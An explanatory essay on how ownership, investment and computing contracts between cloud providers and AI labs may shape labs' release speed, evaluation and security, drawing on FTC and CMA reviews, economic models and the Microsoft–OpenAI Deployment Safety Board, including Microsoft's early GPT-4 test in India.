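# Does vertical integration between cloud providers and AI labs change safety incentives?

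## Who owns, funds and hosts the leading AI labs

Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of production. In AI, the stages are data centres, the models that run in them and the products people use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all three. It runs data centres full of chips it designs itself, owns the AI lab Google DeepMind and puts the lab's models into its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that get much of their computing power, funding and business from the owners of data centres. Both arrangements give a data-centre company a share in what a lab earns and some say over what it does. They may therefore change the lab's safety incentives, meaning what it gains or loses by testing a model for longer, delaying a release or spending more on safeguards and security.

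### Why training and serving models ties labs to clouds

An AI lab develops large general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. It needs computing power both to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running the finished model, which happens each time a user sends a request, is called inference. Both training and inference require large numbers of specialised chips, along with the networks, cooling and electricity to keep them working together.

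A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power from its data centres. The three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are also called hyperscalers. The fullest public account of their dealings with AI labs is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition agency. The costs it reports explain why few labs could operate without a partner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Chips were also scarce. In 2023 developers reported waiting months to rent them, and one said a newcomer without an existing contract could get them only by paying in advance.

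Moving a lab's systems from one cloud to another is slow. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can only rent, and software written for one make of chip often does not work on another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

Cloud providers also sell access to AI models. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure catalogue and Google's Vertex AI let business customers choose among models from many developers, including the cloud provider's own. A lab that sells through them reaches companies that already buy their computing there. The same cloud provider can therefore supply a lab's computing, own shares in it, sell its models and compete with it at the same time.

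### Owned, tied and independent labs

An owned lab is part of a company with its own large data centres. Google DeepMind is the leading example; Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. A tied lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is legally separate but bound to one or more cloud providers by equity, computing contracts or sales agreements. An independent lab has no large cloud provider as owner, major investor or dominant supplier. Few frontier labs are independent in this sense.

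Many deals fall between these arrangements. In 2024, Microsoft licensed the start-up Inflection's technology and hired its leading staff without buying the firm. Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division. Google made a similar deal with Character.ai, and Amazon with Adept. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped the 300 possible pairings among 25 companies in the AI supply chain and found that labs and cloud providers mostly joined up through partnerships rather than mergers. Aguirre tentatively suggests that labs wanted secure access to computing for large training runs, while large technology companies wanted advanced AI across many products without giving up their specialisms.

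The size of a shareholding also doesn't determine where a lab belongs on the scale. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, compares the two best-known partnerships. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft is largely contractual, with Microsoft holding rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. Anthropic has given Amazon no comparable rights, but it has built its training around particular chips, chiefly those designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Moving a model family from one type of chip to another takes a lot of engineering. Two companies can renegotiate a contract in a few weeks if both want to, but technical dependence lasts longer. Anthropic has reduced its technical dependence by using several suppliers.

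### The ties one by one

The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the commission ordered all five companies to hand over agreements and internal documents, and they supplied material until that September. By the time the study came out in January 2025, publicly reported investments totaled $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. Staff had to protect commercial secrets, so many findings refer to "at least one" partnership without naming it.

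Equity is the most familiar tie between cloud providers and AI labs. Amazon and Google both held non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they could profit if its value rose but those shares did not let them elect its directors. In some internal papers, the companies also treated an outright purchase of the lab by its cloud partner as a possibility.

Revenue sharing gives the cloud provider part of a lab's sales revenue, regardless of the value of the lab's shares. FTC staff cited press reports that described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, including sharing of the fees that outside developers pay to connect their software directly to a lab's models. In 2026, however, BCLP knew of no widely reported revenue sharing between Amazon and Anthropic. Confidential documents that the staff had seen confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but the public version of the staff's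 report does not make clear which ones.

Some partnerships also give cloud providers rights of consultation and control. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit until it gave up the seat in July 2024. One person had also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership entitled the cloud provider to advance notice of important decisions. The staff added that such rights varied in how far the providers had used them and in how much they could affect a lab's daily work.

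Exclusivity terms limit which other companies a lab may deal with. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 until the two companies loosened the arrangement in 2025. Parity terms affect when a lab can release models. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold itself, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first. Under such a clause, the launch date depends partly on when the cloud provider is ready to sell the model, though this does not necessarily speed up releases.

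A spending commitment obliges the lab to buy a set amount of computing from its investor. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, as much as Amazon was then investing. The FTC staff called this "circular spending", since much of the investment comes back as cloud revenue. One provider had publicly described its investment and its cloud contract as handled by separate teams, but internal papers suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that its risk was small, because it could resell or use any capacity the lab failed to pay for.

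The last kind of tie is access to sensitive information. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and one provider saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. Another provider valued its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", a phrase FTC staff quoted in a summary of the study. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

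Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the study because it shed light on the three partnerships, but they objected to its chapter on "areas to watch" (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). In that chapter, staff discussed how the partnerships might restrict other developers' access to chips and talent, make it harder for labs to switch clouds, and give providers an unfair information advantage. Ferguson called this speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered five companies, and the staff themselves had written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond its scope. Ferguson thought readers should skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

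The objection doesn't undermine the description of the terms, but it has some force against the rest. A right to be consulted means that a cloud provider could press a lab to launch sooner or test for longer. It doesn't establish whether any provider did so, and FTC staff were studying competition, not safety.

### Does the cloud company control the lab?

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked a narrower question about these partnerships and one more, between Microsoft and the French lab Mistral. The CMA can review a merger only if one company gains control over another, and British law recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to sway a company's commercial policy. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without owning a majority of the votes. A controlling interest, the highest level, is full legal control.

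A cloud provider can reach the first level, material influence, without owning any shares in a lab. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a computing or sales agreement may confer such influence if it makes the lab dependent on the provider. Signs of dependence include exclusive supply, or a requirement that the lab get the provider's consent before commercialising its own technology. The Mistral partnership, the smallest of the four, had neither feature. Microsoft had invested €15 million, convertible into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and supplied a modest part of the lab's computing.

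Google's larger involvement with Anthropic also fell short of material influence. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Google had no voting rights or board seat. Google could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. Internal documents showed extensive contact between the two firms, mostly on technical matters.

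The CMA never determined whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, though its decision is sometimes taken as a finding that Amazon had none. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant UK market. The case could have gone further only if at least one of these facts had been different.

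The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, weeks after the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (CMA, 2025) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, which Microsoft acknowledged, and that it now had a high degree of influence. It did not find de facto control. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and although Altman might not have returned without its help, OpenAI's staff and executives had also pressed for his return. OpenAI had raised money from other investors too, and had pursued deals that did not suit Microsoft.

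Microsoft's supply of computing was one of the main sources of its influence over OpenAI. The CMA found that Microsoft's power over that supply let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. By the time of the decision, the companies had agreed that OpenAI could buy some new capacity elsewhere, which reduced that power and weighed against a finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

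All of this concerns commercial policy. Safety comes up once, in OpenAI's statement to the authority that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. This is the most direct statement about safety in any of the four reviews, but a company arguing that its investor had no influence over it would be expected to say this. OpenAI later told the same inquiry that Microsoft had several ways to put pressure on it.

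### The ties in late 2026

The partnerships have grown a great deal since those reviews. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces the newer investments by Microsoft and Amazon through their financial reports. The table lists these investments alongside the ownership of the other leading labs. Not every company publishes its terms, so the last column gives the date of the latest information for each.

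| Lab | Owner | Main investors | Main computing suppliers | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Separate company under a nonprofit's control | Microsoft, Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Separate public benefit corporation | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | Google | 2026 |
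| Meta's AI teams | Meta | Meta | Meta's own data centres, with some rented capacity | 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX | Its own data centres | 2026 |
| Amazon's model teams | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | August 2026 |
| Microsoft's model team (MAI) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | August 2026 |
| Mistral | Separate company | ASML, Nvidia, Microsoft (small stake) | Several clouds, including Microsoft | 2025 |
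| Alibaba's Qwen team | Alibaba | Alibaba | Alibaba | 2026 |
| ByteDance's Seed team | ByteDance | ByteDance | ByteDance | 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Separate company | Alibaba, Tencent | Rented clouds, including Alibaba | 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Founder and the hedge fund High-Flyer | High-Flyer | Largely its own chips | 2025 |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Meta and SpaceX both own large data centres, so their labs count as owned labs, although neither company is a cloud provider on the scale of Amazon. DeepSeek came closest to independence, at least in early 2025.

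Amazon and Microsoft now each hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google owns Google DeepMind and part of Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, which had until then been the partner of Microsoft, Amazon's chief rival in cloud computing. In April Amazon put another $5 billion into Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Anthropic in turn promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years. Microsoft has also invested in Mistral.

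The labs also matter to their investors' finances. Microsoft took $24.1 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimated could be around 70% of its AI revenue. Amazon's second-quarter net profit rose to $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its holding in Anthropic. Both companies are also building their own models, and Microsoft released seven in June.

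When labs use several cloud providers and providers invest in several labs, a lab's incentives could shift in either direction. A lab with several suppliers depends less on any one of them and could more easily refuse a request to hurry. A cloud provider with a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic loses less if one of them delays a launch, because some of the customers may go to the other. But labs have now made such large spending commitments that they need rapidly growing sales to meet them, whoever their shareholders are. The overlap also makes it harder to learn about the effect of cloud investment by comparing labs. OpenAI and Anthropic share two of their largest backers, so differences in how they behave are unlikely to come simply from having a cloud investor.

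### What to compare

If ownership and contracts affect safety, the effect should appear in what labs do. Outsiders can at least partly check three outcomes.

Release speed is the time between one major model and the next and, where the dates are known, the time between the end of training and the public launch. Speed becomes a safety concern when it reduces the time for finding and fixing problems. A lab with more staff and chips for testing may be able to release quickly without being careless.

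Evaluation covers which tests a lab runs on a model's dangerous capabilities and behaviour, how long they last, whether outsiders take part and whether the results can stop a launch. Labs disclose part of this in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. A system card, which some labs call a model card, describes a particular model's tests, risks and safeguards. A lab can publish a long card after rushed testing, so the publication date and the time testers had matter as well as the contents.

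Security means protecting model weights, and the systems that hold them, against theft, sabotage and misuse by insiders. It is the hardest of the three to observe, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. The data-centre owner also matters most directly here, since the weights usually sit on its machines.

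## How integration can raise or lower spending on safety

A profit-seeking company spends money on safety as long as each extra dollar brings back at least a dollar. A merger between a lab and a data-centre company can change that return. The merged company may collect more of the gain from a safer model, or have more to lose in an accident. Cheap computing may put it so far ahead of its rivals that it can slow down without losing its lead, while a threat to its older products may make it hurry. A merger also changes who can object to a launch. Some of these effects raise spending on safety and others lower it, and each depends on conditions that hold only for some labs.

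### Who collects the gain from a safer model

Suppose a lab makes its model less likely to give bad legal advice. A travel agency that uses the model in its booking chatbot then gets fewer complaints. The agency benefits first, and the lab gets a share of the benefit only if it can charge the agency more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically, with one AI provider selling to several competing companies.

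The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each customer then bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, the customers decide how much safety training to add with data from their own business. Finally, they compete for consumers by choosing how much to produce. In the basic version, the customers bear the whole cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation, so the provider gains from safety only through the fee.

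By the time the provider and a customer bargain over fees, the provider has already spent money on safety that it cannot get back. They then split the customer's gain from using the model, and the provider's share depends on its bargaining power. Because the provider pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit, it may do too little of it. Customers as a group would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, and the resulting fees do not cover the extra work.

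For example, suppose that spending $n million on safety produces a gain of $20√n million for the lab and its customers together, so each extra million adds less than the one before. A lab that keeps half the gain maximises 10√n − n. Its return on the next dollar is 5/√n, which falls to one dollar at n = 25, so it spends $25 million. A merged company keeps the whole gain, so it maximises 20√n − n and spends $100 million. The joint gain after costs rises from $75 million to $100 million. The separate lab would not spend $100 million, because its half of the gain would only just cover the cost.

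More spending by the lab does not always make the product safer. The example matches one case of Tsoy's formulas, in which customers pay a flat subscription and do some safety work themselves. Each customer has a target level of safety and does whatever work the provider leaves undone to reach it. If the provider does more, customers do less, and the final product is exactly as safe as before. The merger then saves money but doesn't prevent any accidents. The provider's work makes products safer only once it exceeds what customers would have done themselves, which is more likely when the provider has many customers.

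Competition among the customers gives them a separate reason to spend on safety. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from other agencies, so part of its gain is their loss. Customers therefore generally spend more on safety than the "industry-profit-optimal" level, which would maximise the combined profits of the provider and all its customers. For example, with five customers selling fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and accident costs that fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that customers aim for nearly twice that level.

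Tsoy does not study mergers, so this is an inference. A single company that owned the provider and all its customers would choose levels of safety spending close to those that maximize industry profit. They would differ somewhat because the customers in Tsoy's calculation coordinate their safety spending and fees but still compete for sales. The merged company would tend to spend more on making the underlying model safer, since it would no longer lose part of the gain in bargaining. It would spend less on making each product safer, since it would gain nothing by taking sales from itself. If much of the value of safety came from competition between customers, safety spending on the underlying model could fall as well.

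Real mergers are less complete, because many companies besides the cloud provider build products on the lab's models. After buying the lab, the provider would collect the whole gain on its own products but would still bargain with the other companies and compete with their products. The rise in spending on the model therefore seems more likely than the fall in spending on products. A contract could have much the same effect as a merger if both sides agreed on the safety work and its price before the lab spent the money. They would have to describe the work in advance and check that the lab had done it, which is easier for a fixed set of tests than for open-ended research.

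A lab loses the most if someone steals its model weights, but its cloud provider controls many of the defences. Unless the contract makes the provider pay for a theft, the provider has too little reason to prevent one. A company that owned both the weights and the machines would consider the whole loss when deciding how much to spend on security.

The main limit of this argument is that Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The analysis covers lesser errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. Customers notice such errors and will pay to avoid them. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most victims would have bought nothing from the lab or its owner, so a merger would not let the two companies collect the benefit of preventing it.

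### Who pays after an accident

Liability is one way to make companies account for harm to outsiders. In an extension of the analysis, Tsoy moves part of the customers' liability for accidents to the provider. Safety spending doesn't change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. This result assumes whichever company is liable can pay.

Many companies are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the worst harm they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost the public billions, but a court could take only the company's $100 million. The company may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

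The effect on a lab is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that an accident would do $100 billion of harm, and that its probability is 0.1/(1+s) if the lab spends s billion dollars on safety. The probability is then 10% with no spending and 5% after the first billion. If the most the lab can lose is L billion dollars, it minimises its spending plus its expected loss, s + 0.1L/(1+s), by choosing s = √(0.1L) − 1.

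A firm that can lose only 20 spends about 0.41 and has about a 7.1% chance of an accident. A firm that can lose the full 100 spends about 2.16, and its chance of an accident is about 3.2%. A firm that can lose 10 or less spends nothing. Shavell proved more generally that a company that must pay for any harm it causes takes no care if its assets are below some level, and that above this level care rises with assets.

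The limit on losses also affects whether a firm launches a model. Safety spending and expected liability together come to about $1.8 billion for the firm with 20 at stake and $5.3 billion for the firm with 100 at stake. If a model would earn $3 billion before those costs, only the firm with 20 at stake launches it, even though that launch brings expected harm of $7.1 billion.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under negligence, because a firm that meets the standard is not liable. If the law required spending of 2.16 in the example, a firm with more than 25 at stake would comply, but the firm with 20 would still find it cheaper to take the risk. However, MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*,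 found that firms take more care under strict liability when precautions require money rather than effort, so the advantage of negligence depends on the assumptions.

A merger reduces the judgment-proof problem only if it puts more assets at risk. Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so a cloud provider that owns a fifth of a lab, or all of it, can ordinarily lose no more than the value of its shares. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused (known as piercing the corporate veil). Shavell expects extending liability in this way to reduce risk to the extent that the additional party has assets at stake and can control the firm that causes the harm. A merger therefore has the largest effect where the lab becomes part of the parent company itself, or where the parent sells the model and victims can sue it directly. Owners can also reduce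 the assets at risk by placing risky work in separate companies that own little, and oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez spill offers evidence on how often they do.

Voluntary insurance is unlikely to replace a rich parent, because a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Part of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never have to pay. Compulsory insurance works well in Shavell's analysis if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer cannot, the firm may take less care than it would with no insurance. A parent company has an advantage over an insurer because it can inspect its own lab's testing more easily.

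Cloud providers have put tens of billions of dollars into the leading labs, so these labs are also no longer poor. In the example, a lab whose owners already have 100 at stake would spend no more on safety after a merger, because it can already lose as much as the accident would cost. Much of a lab's value might disappear after a disaster instead of going to the victims, but its shareholders would still lose that value, so they still have a reason to be cautious. A richer parent matters when the harm exceeds what the lab could lose. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, a firm with 100 at stake would still spend 2.16, while a firm with 1,000 at stake would spend 9. For a catastrophe larger than any company's assets, owned and separate labs would both be judgment-proof.

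### Cheap computing and the race between labs

Legal exposure matters less if a lab expects to lose its market by waiting. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects developers racing each other. In the model, each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all developers. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone, including the winner. Safety may also become harder to achieve as a system becomes more capable.

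If computing becomes cheaper for everyone, developers can afford more of both performance and safety, and the outcome depends on which grows faster. In one illustration, safety and performance each rise with the square root of the computing spent on them. Cheaper computing then makes a disaster more likely if a 1% rise in performance, with no extra safety work, lowers safety by more than 1%. If it lowers safety by 2%, a developer that doubles the computing it spends on each cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%.

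A discount for only one developer can lower or raise safety, depending on its size. If the discount is small, the favoured developer spends more on performance, its rivals spend less on safety to keep up, and overall safety may fall. If it is large enough, the rivals can no longer compete in practice, so the favoured developer can put less into performance and use its cheap computing on safety. As the price it pays for computing approaches zero, the probability of a safe outcome in the model approaches 100%. Jensen and colleagues did not prove this algebraically, but they found the same pattern when they solved the model by computer for many combinations of assumptions.

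The effect also depends on which developer gets the discount. When greater performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve, halving the price for the more productive developer gives a better result than halving it for the other. When performance and safety conflict severely, the safest choice is to give no discount, unless it could be large enough to end the race. Giving the discount to the more careful developer does not reliably help. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it helps when that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does. A modest difference in their views may not be enough, because the rival may respond to the discount by cutting its own safety work.

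The result about very large discounts assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, so a developer that is far ahead gains nothing from a still better model. This assumption fits AI poorly, because real labs can earn more from more capable models even when no rival is close. A lab with a long lead might therefore keep using its discounted computing to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold in that case.

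They mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft's Azure cloud as an example of special pricing for computing. Such a deal resembles the subsidy in their model if it lowers the price of each additional unit of computing, excludes the lab's close rivals and is large enough that they can't catch up. A fixed credit that the lab would use up anyway doesn't lower the price of the next unit. An investment isn't a discount if the investor receives shares of equal value. Under a take-or-pay commitment, a lab owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The lab can then use spare capacity for testing at little extra cost, but it must also cover the payment with sales.

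A lab owned by a cloud provider can get computing at cost. This discount is smaller than it looks when chips are scarce, because the parent gives up the rent an outside customer would have paid for them. Its managers may count that lost rent when a safety team asks for more testing.

By late 2026, Amazon and Google each supplied more than one leading lab, so any discounts they gave looked more like a general fall in the price of computing than a decisive subsidy to one developer. In that case, whether the discounts improve safety depends on how much harder it becomes to make models safe as they improve.

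### An older business to protect

Most companies that own large data centres also sell something else, such as advertising, office software or retail goods. If such a company owns an AI lab, a scandal over the lab's model could drive away customers of those other products or prompt regulators to act against the whole company. A separate lab has only its own business to lose. An owned lab therefore has an added reason for caution, even where no court would award damages.

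A company with a large existing business can also delay a launch to protect its profits. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, describes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from introducing a better technology, because the monopolist loses the profits it was making from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. For example, a company with a profitable search engine may be slow to release a chatbot that would draw users away from search. The delay gives the company time for testing but does not ensure that it uses the time that way.

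Arrow assumed that the monopolist was secure, meaning that it would keep making substantial sales even if it did not innovate (Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*). Richard Gilbert and David Newbery changed that assumption in 1982 by letting a newcomer compete for the same invention. The monopolist could then lose its existing profits if the newcomer invented it first.

An established company has more to gain from launching a new product if a newcomer would otherwise launch it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company earns 100 from its old product and would earn 110 by selling both products. If a newcomer launched the new product instead, the newcomer would earn 60 and the established company's profit would fall to 20. The established company therefore gains only 10 by launching if no newcomer would enter, but 90 (110 minus 20) if a newcomer is certain to launch otherwise.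 That 90 is more than the newcomer's 60 because competition between the two would reduce their total profit from 110 to 80.

Now suppose that a hurried launch also risks a scandal, with an expected cost to the established company of 20. If no rival is close to launching, the company loses more by hurrying than it gains. But it will prefer to hurry once it thinks the chance of a rival launch is greater than one in eight. The older business makes the company cautious at first and hasty once a rival launch seems likely enough, even though its legal exposure and its managers' concern for safety haven't changed.

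Gilbert lists the conditions behind the 1982 result, and AI meets few of them. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win a patent, the patent must keep everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. A lab that builds a chatbot first can't stop others from building their own. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if success is uncertain and the invention makes the old product obsolete, the monopolist again invests less than the newcomer. The comparison is even harder for new products, since a monopolist may profit from selling the old and new versions side by side.

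These models concern how much firms invest in inventions, so applying them to how long firms test a product before release is an inference. The threat from rivals still matters as much as the size of the older business. The type of business matters too, because a chatbot may replace a search engine but needs rented computing whichever lab makes it. A cloud company with no search engine therefore has less to fear from a rival lab's success and may earn money from it.

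### A second company able to object

A separate lab's contracts with its cloud provider can give the provider advance notice of a launch, access to test results beforehand or a veto. In a merged company, the safety staff and the people who want to launch ultimately report to the same executives.

A cloud provider improves a lab's safety only if it learns of a danger in time, has the right to delay the launch and has something to gain by using that right. Even a close partner may not learn of a problem in time, as Microsoft found when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a provider that expects revenue from a new model has much the same reason to launch it as the lab does. The provider may also delay a launch for commercial reasons, as the parity terms that FTC staff described allow.

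Two companies also catch more flaws when they test independently. If each catches 60% of serious flaws, together they catch 84%. If the second only reads the first one's test results, it may add nothing. Each company may also do less because it expects the other to find the problem, and a vague contract makes this worse.

When the cloud provider and the AI lab are one company, its chief executive can see all the test results, move staff to a problem and halt a launch across every product without negotiating with another company. Two separate companies may have to bargain over a danger that their contract does not cover while the launch date approaches. But the chief executive of a merged company can also overrule the safety staff, who have no contractual right to stop a launch and may risk their jobs by objecting. Outsiders may never hear of the dispute. The company can partly make up for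 this by giving a board committee or an outside reviewer the power to delay a launch.

### What each mechanism predicts

The table shows the expected effect of ownership by a data-centre company, compared with a similar lab that stays separate. Several mechanisms predict the same behaviour. For example, an owned lab could be slow and careful because of its parent's legal exposure or because it is protecting a secure older business. A rival's launch helps distinguish these explanations, because it threatens the older business but doesn't change the legal exposure.

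| Mechanism | Condition | Release speed | Evaluation | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the benefit | The owner sells products built on the model, and a contract could not secure the same safety work | Slower if the extra work takes time | More testing of the underlying model, possibly less of each product | More spending, because one company bears the whole loss from a theft |
| Liability | The parent's own assets are at risk, and the harm exceeds what the lab could lose | Slower | More | More, if the company would be liable for misuse of stolen weights |
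| Racing, large discount | Cheap computing puts one lab out of its rivals' reach, and a still better model would earn it little more | Slower | More | More |
| Racing, small or shared discount | Rivals stay close, and safety gets much harder as models improve | Faster | Less, relative to the model's abilities | Less, if security competes with performance for money |
| Older business, secure | No rival is close to launching a replacement | Slower | More, if the company uses the time for testing | More, to avoid a scandal |
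| Older business, threatened | A rival is likely to launch first | Faster | Less time before launch | Less time to prepare defences |
| Internal checks | A separate cloud provider would have had the information, the right and a reason to object | Faster, with one approval fewer | Fewer independent reviews | Fewer gaps between two companies' defences, but no outside check |

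## Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. The board gave each company access to the test results and a say in the launch, both of which a separate partner needs in order to check a lab. Lawsuits and leaks have since exposed more of this partnership than of any other between a lab and a cloud provider, including how the companies treated the board. The companies' announcements show how each stood to profit as they rewrote their contract.

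### The Deployment Safety Board on paper

Microsoft described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in a further product. Teams prepared a file for the board on the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The file drew on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its failures, and sometimes on outside evaluations. The review also included a search for abilities nobody had yet noticed in the model. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

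Microsoft then ran its own review of each product, because some safeguards, such as filters on a chatbot's replies, exist in the product but not in the underlying model.

The board had to be joint because either company could release a new model to the public. Microsoft's licence let it use OpenAI's models in its own products, so a review that bound only OpenAI would have missed many launches. But when Microsoft described the board, it mentioned no voting rule and no penalty for skipping a review.

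### The test in India

OpenAI gave Microsoft an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. Microsoft had already been testing a chat feature on users in India since late 2020, at first with older models, according to a company statement that Semafor published in 2023. Sometime in 2022, Microsoft put the early GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, in India without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board.

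At least one director of OpenAI's nonprofit learned of the breach in India by chance. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee stopped the director Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode "just was kind of completely ignored". The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account a year earlier, in which Altman attended the meeting and kept quiet about the breach, according to a summary in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

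Who decided to skip the review is less clear. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on the New Yorker article, says that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead, which would mean that a cloud provider overrode its lab. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft kept the test from OpenAI's leaders. That is hard to reconcile with the advice, since someone at OpenAI must have known about the plan before advising against it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, instead took the Wall Street Journal's account to mean that Altman allowed the test. In that case, the lab's chief executive let the cloud provider bypass a check that both companies had promised to use.

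In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused OpenAI of recklessness. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said some staff suspected Microsoft of putting a newer version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted at the time that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

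The test came up again in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in Oakland. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024. She testified that the model itself posed little risk, but that the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to the news site NeuronFeed. OpenAI's lawyers pressed her to agree that its approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own lab, xAI. They also asked whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing, such as Microsoft supplied. Campbell replied that commercial products needed it but the mission did not necessarily, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

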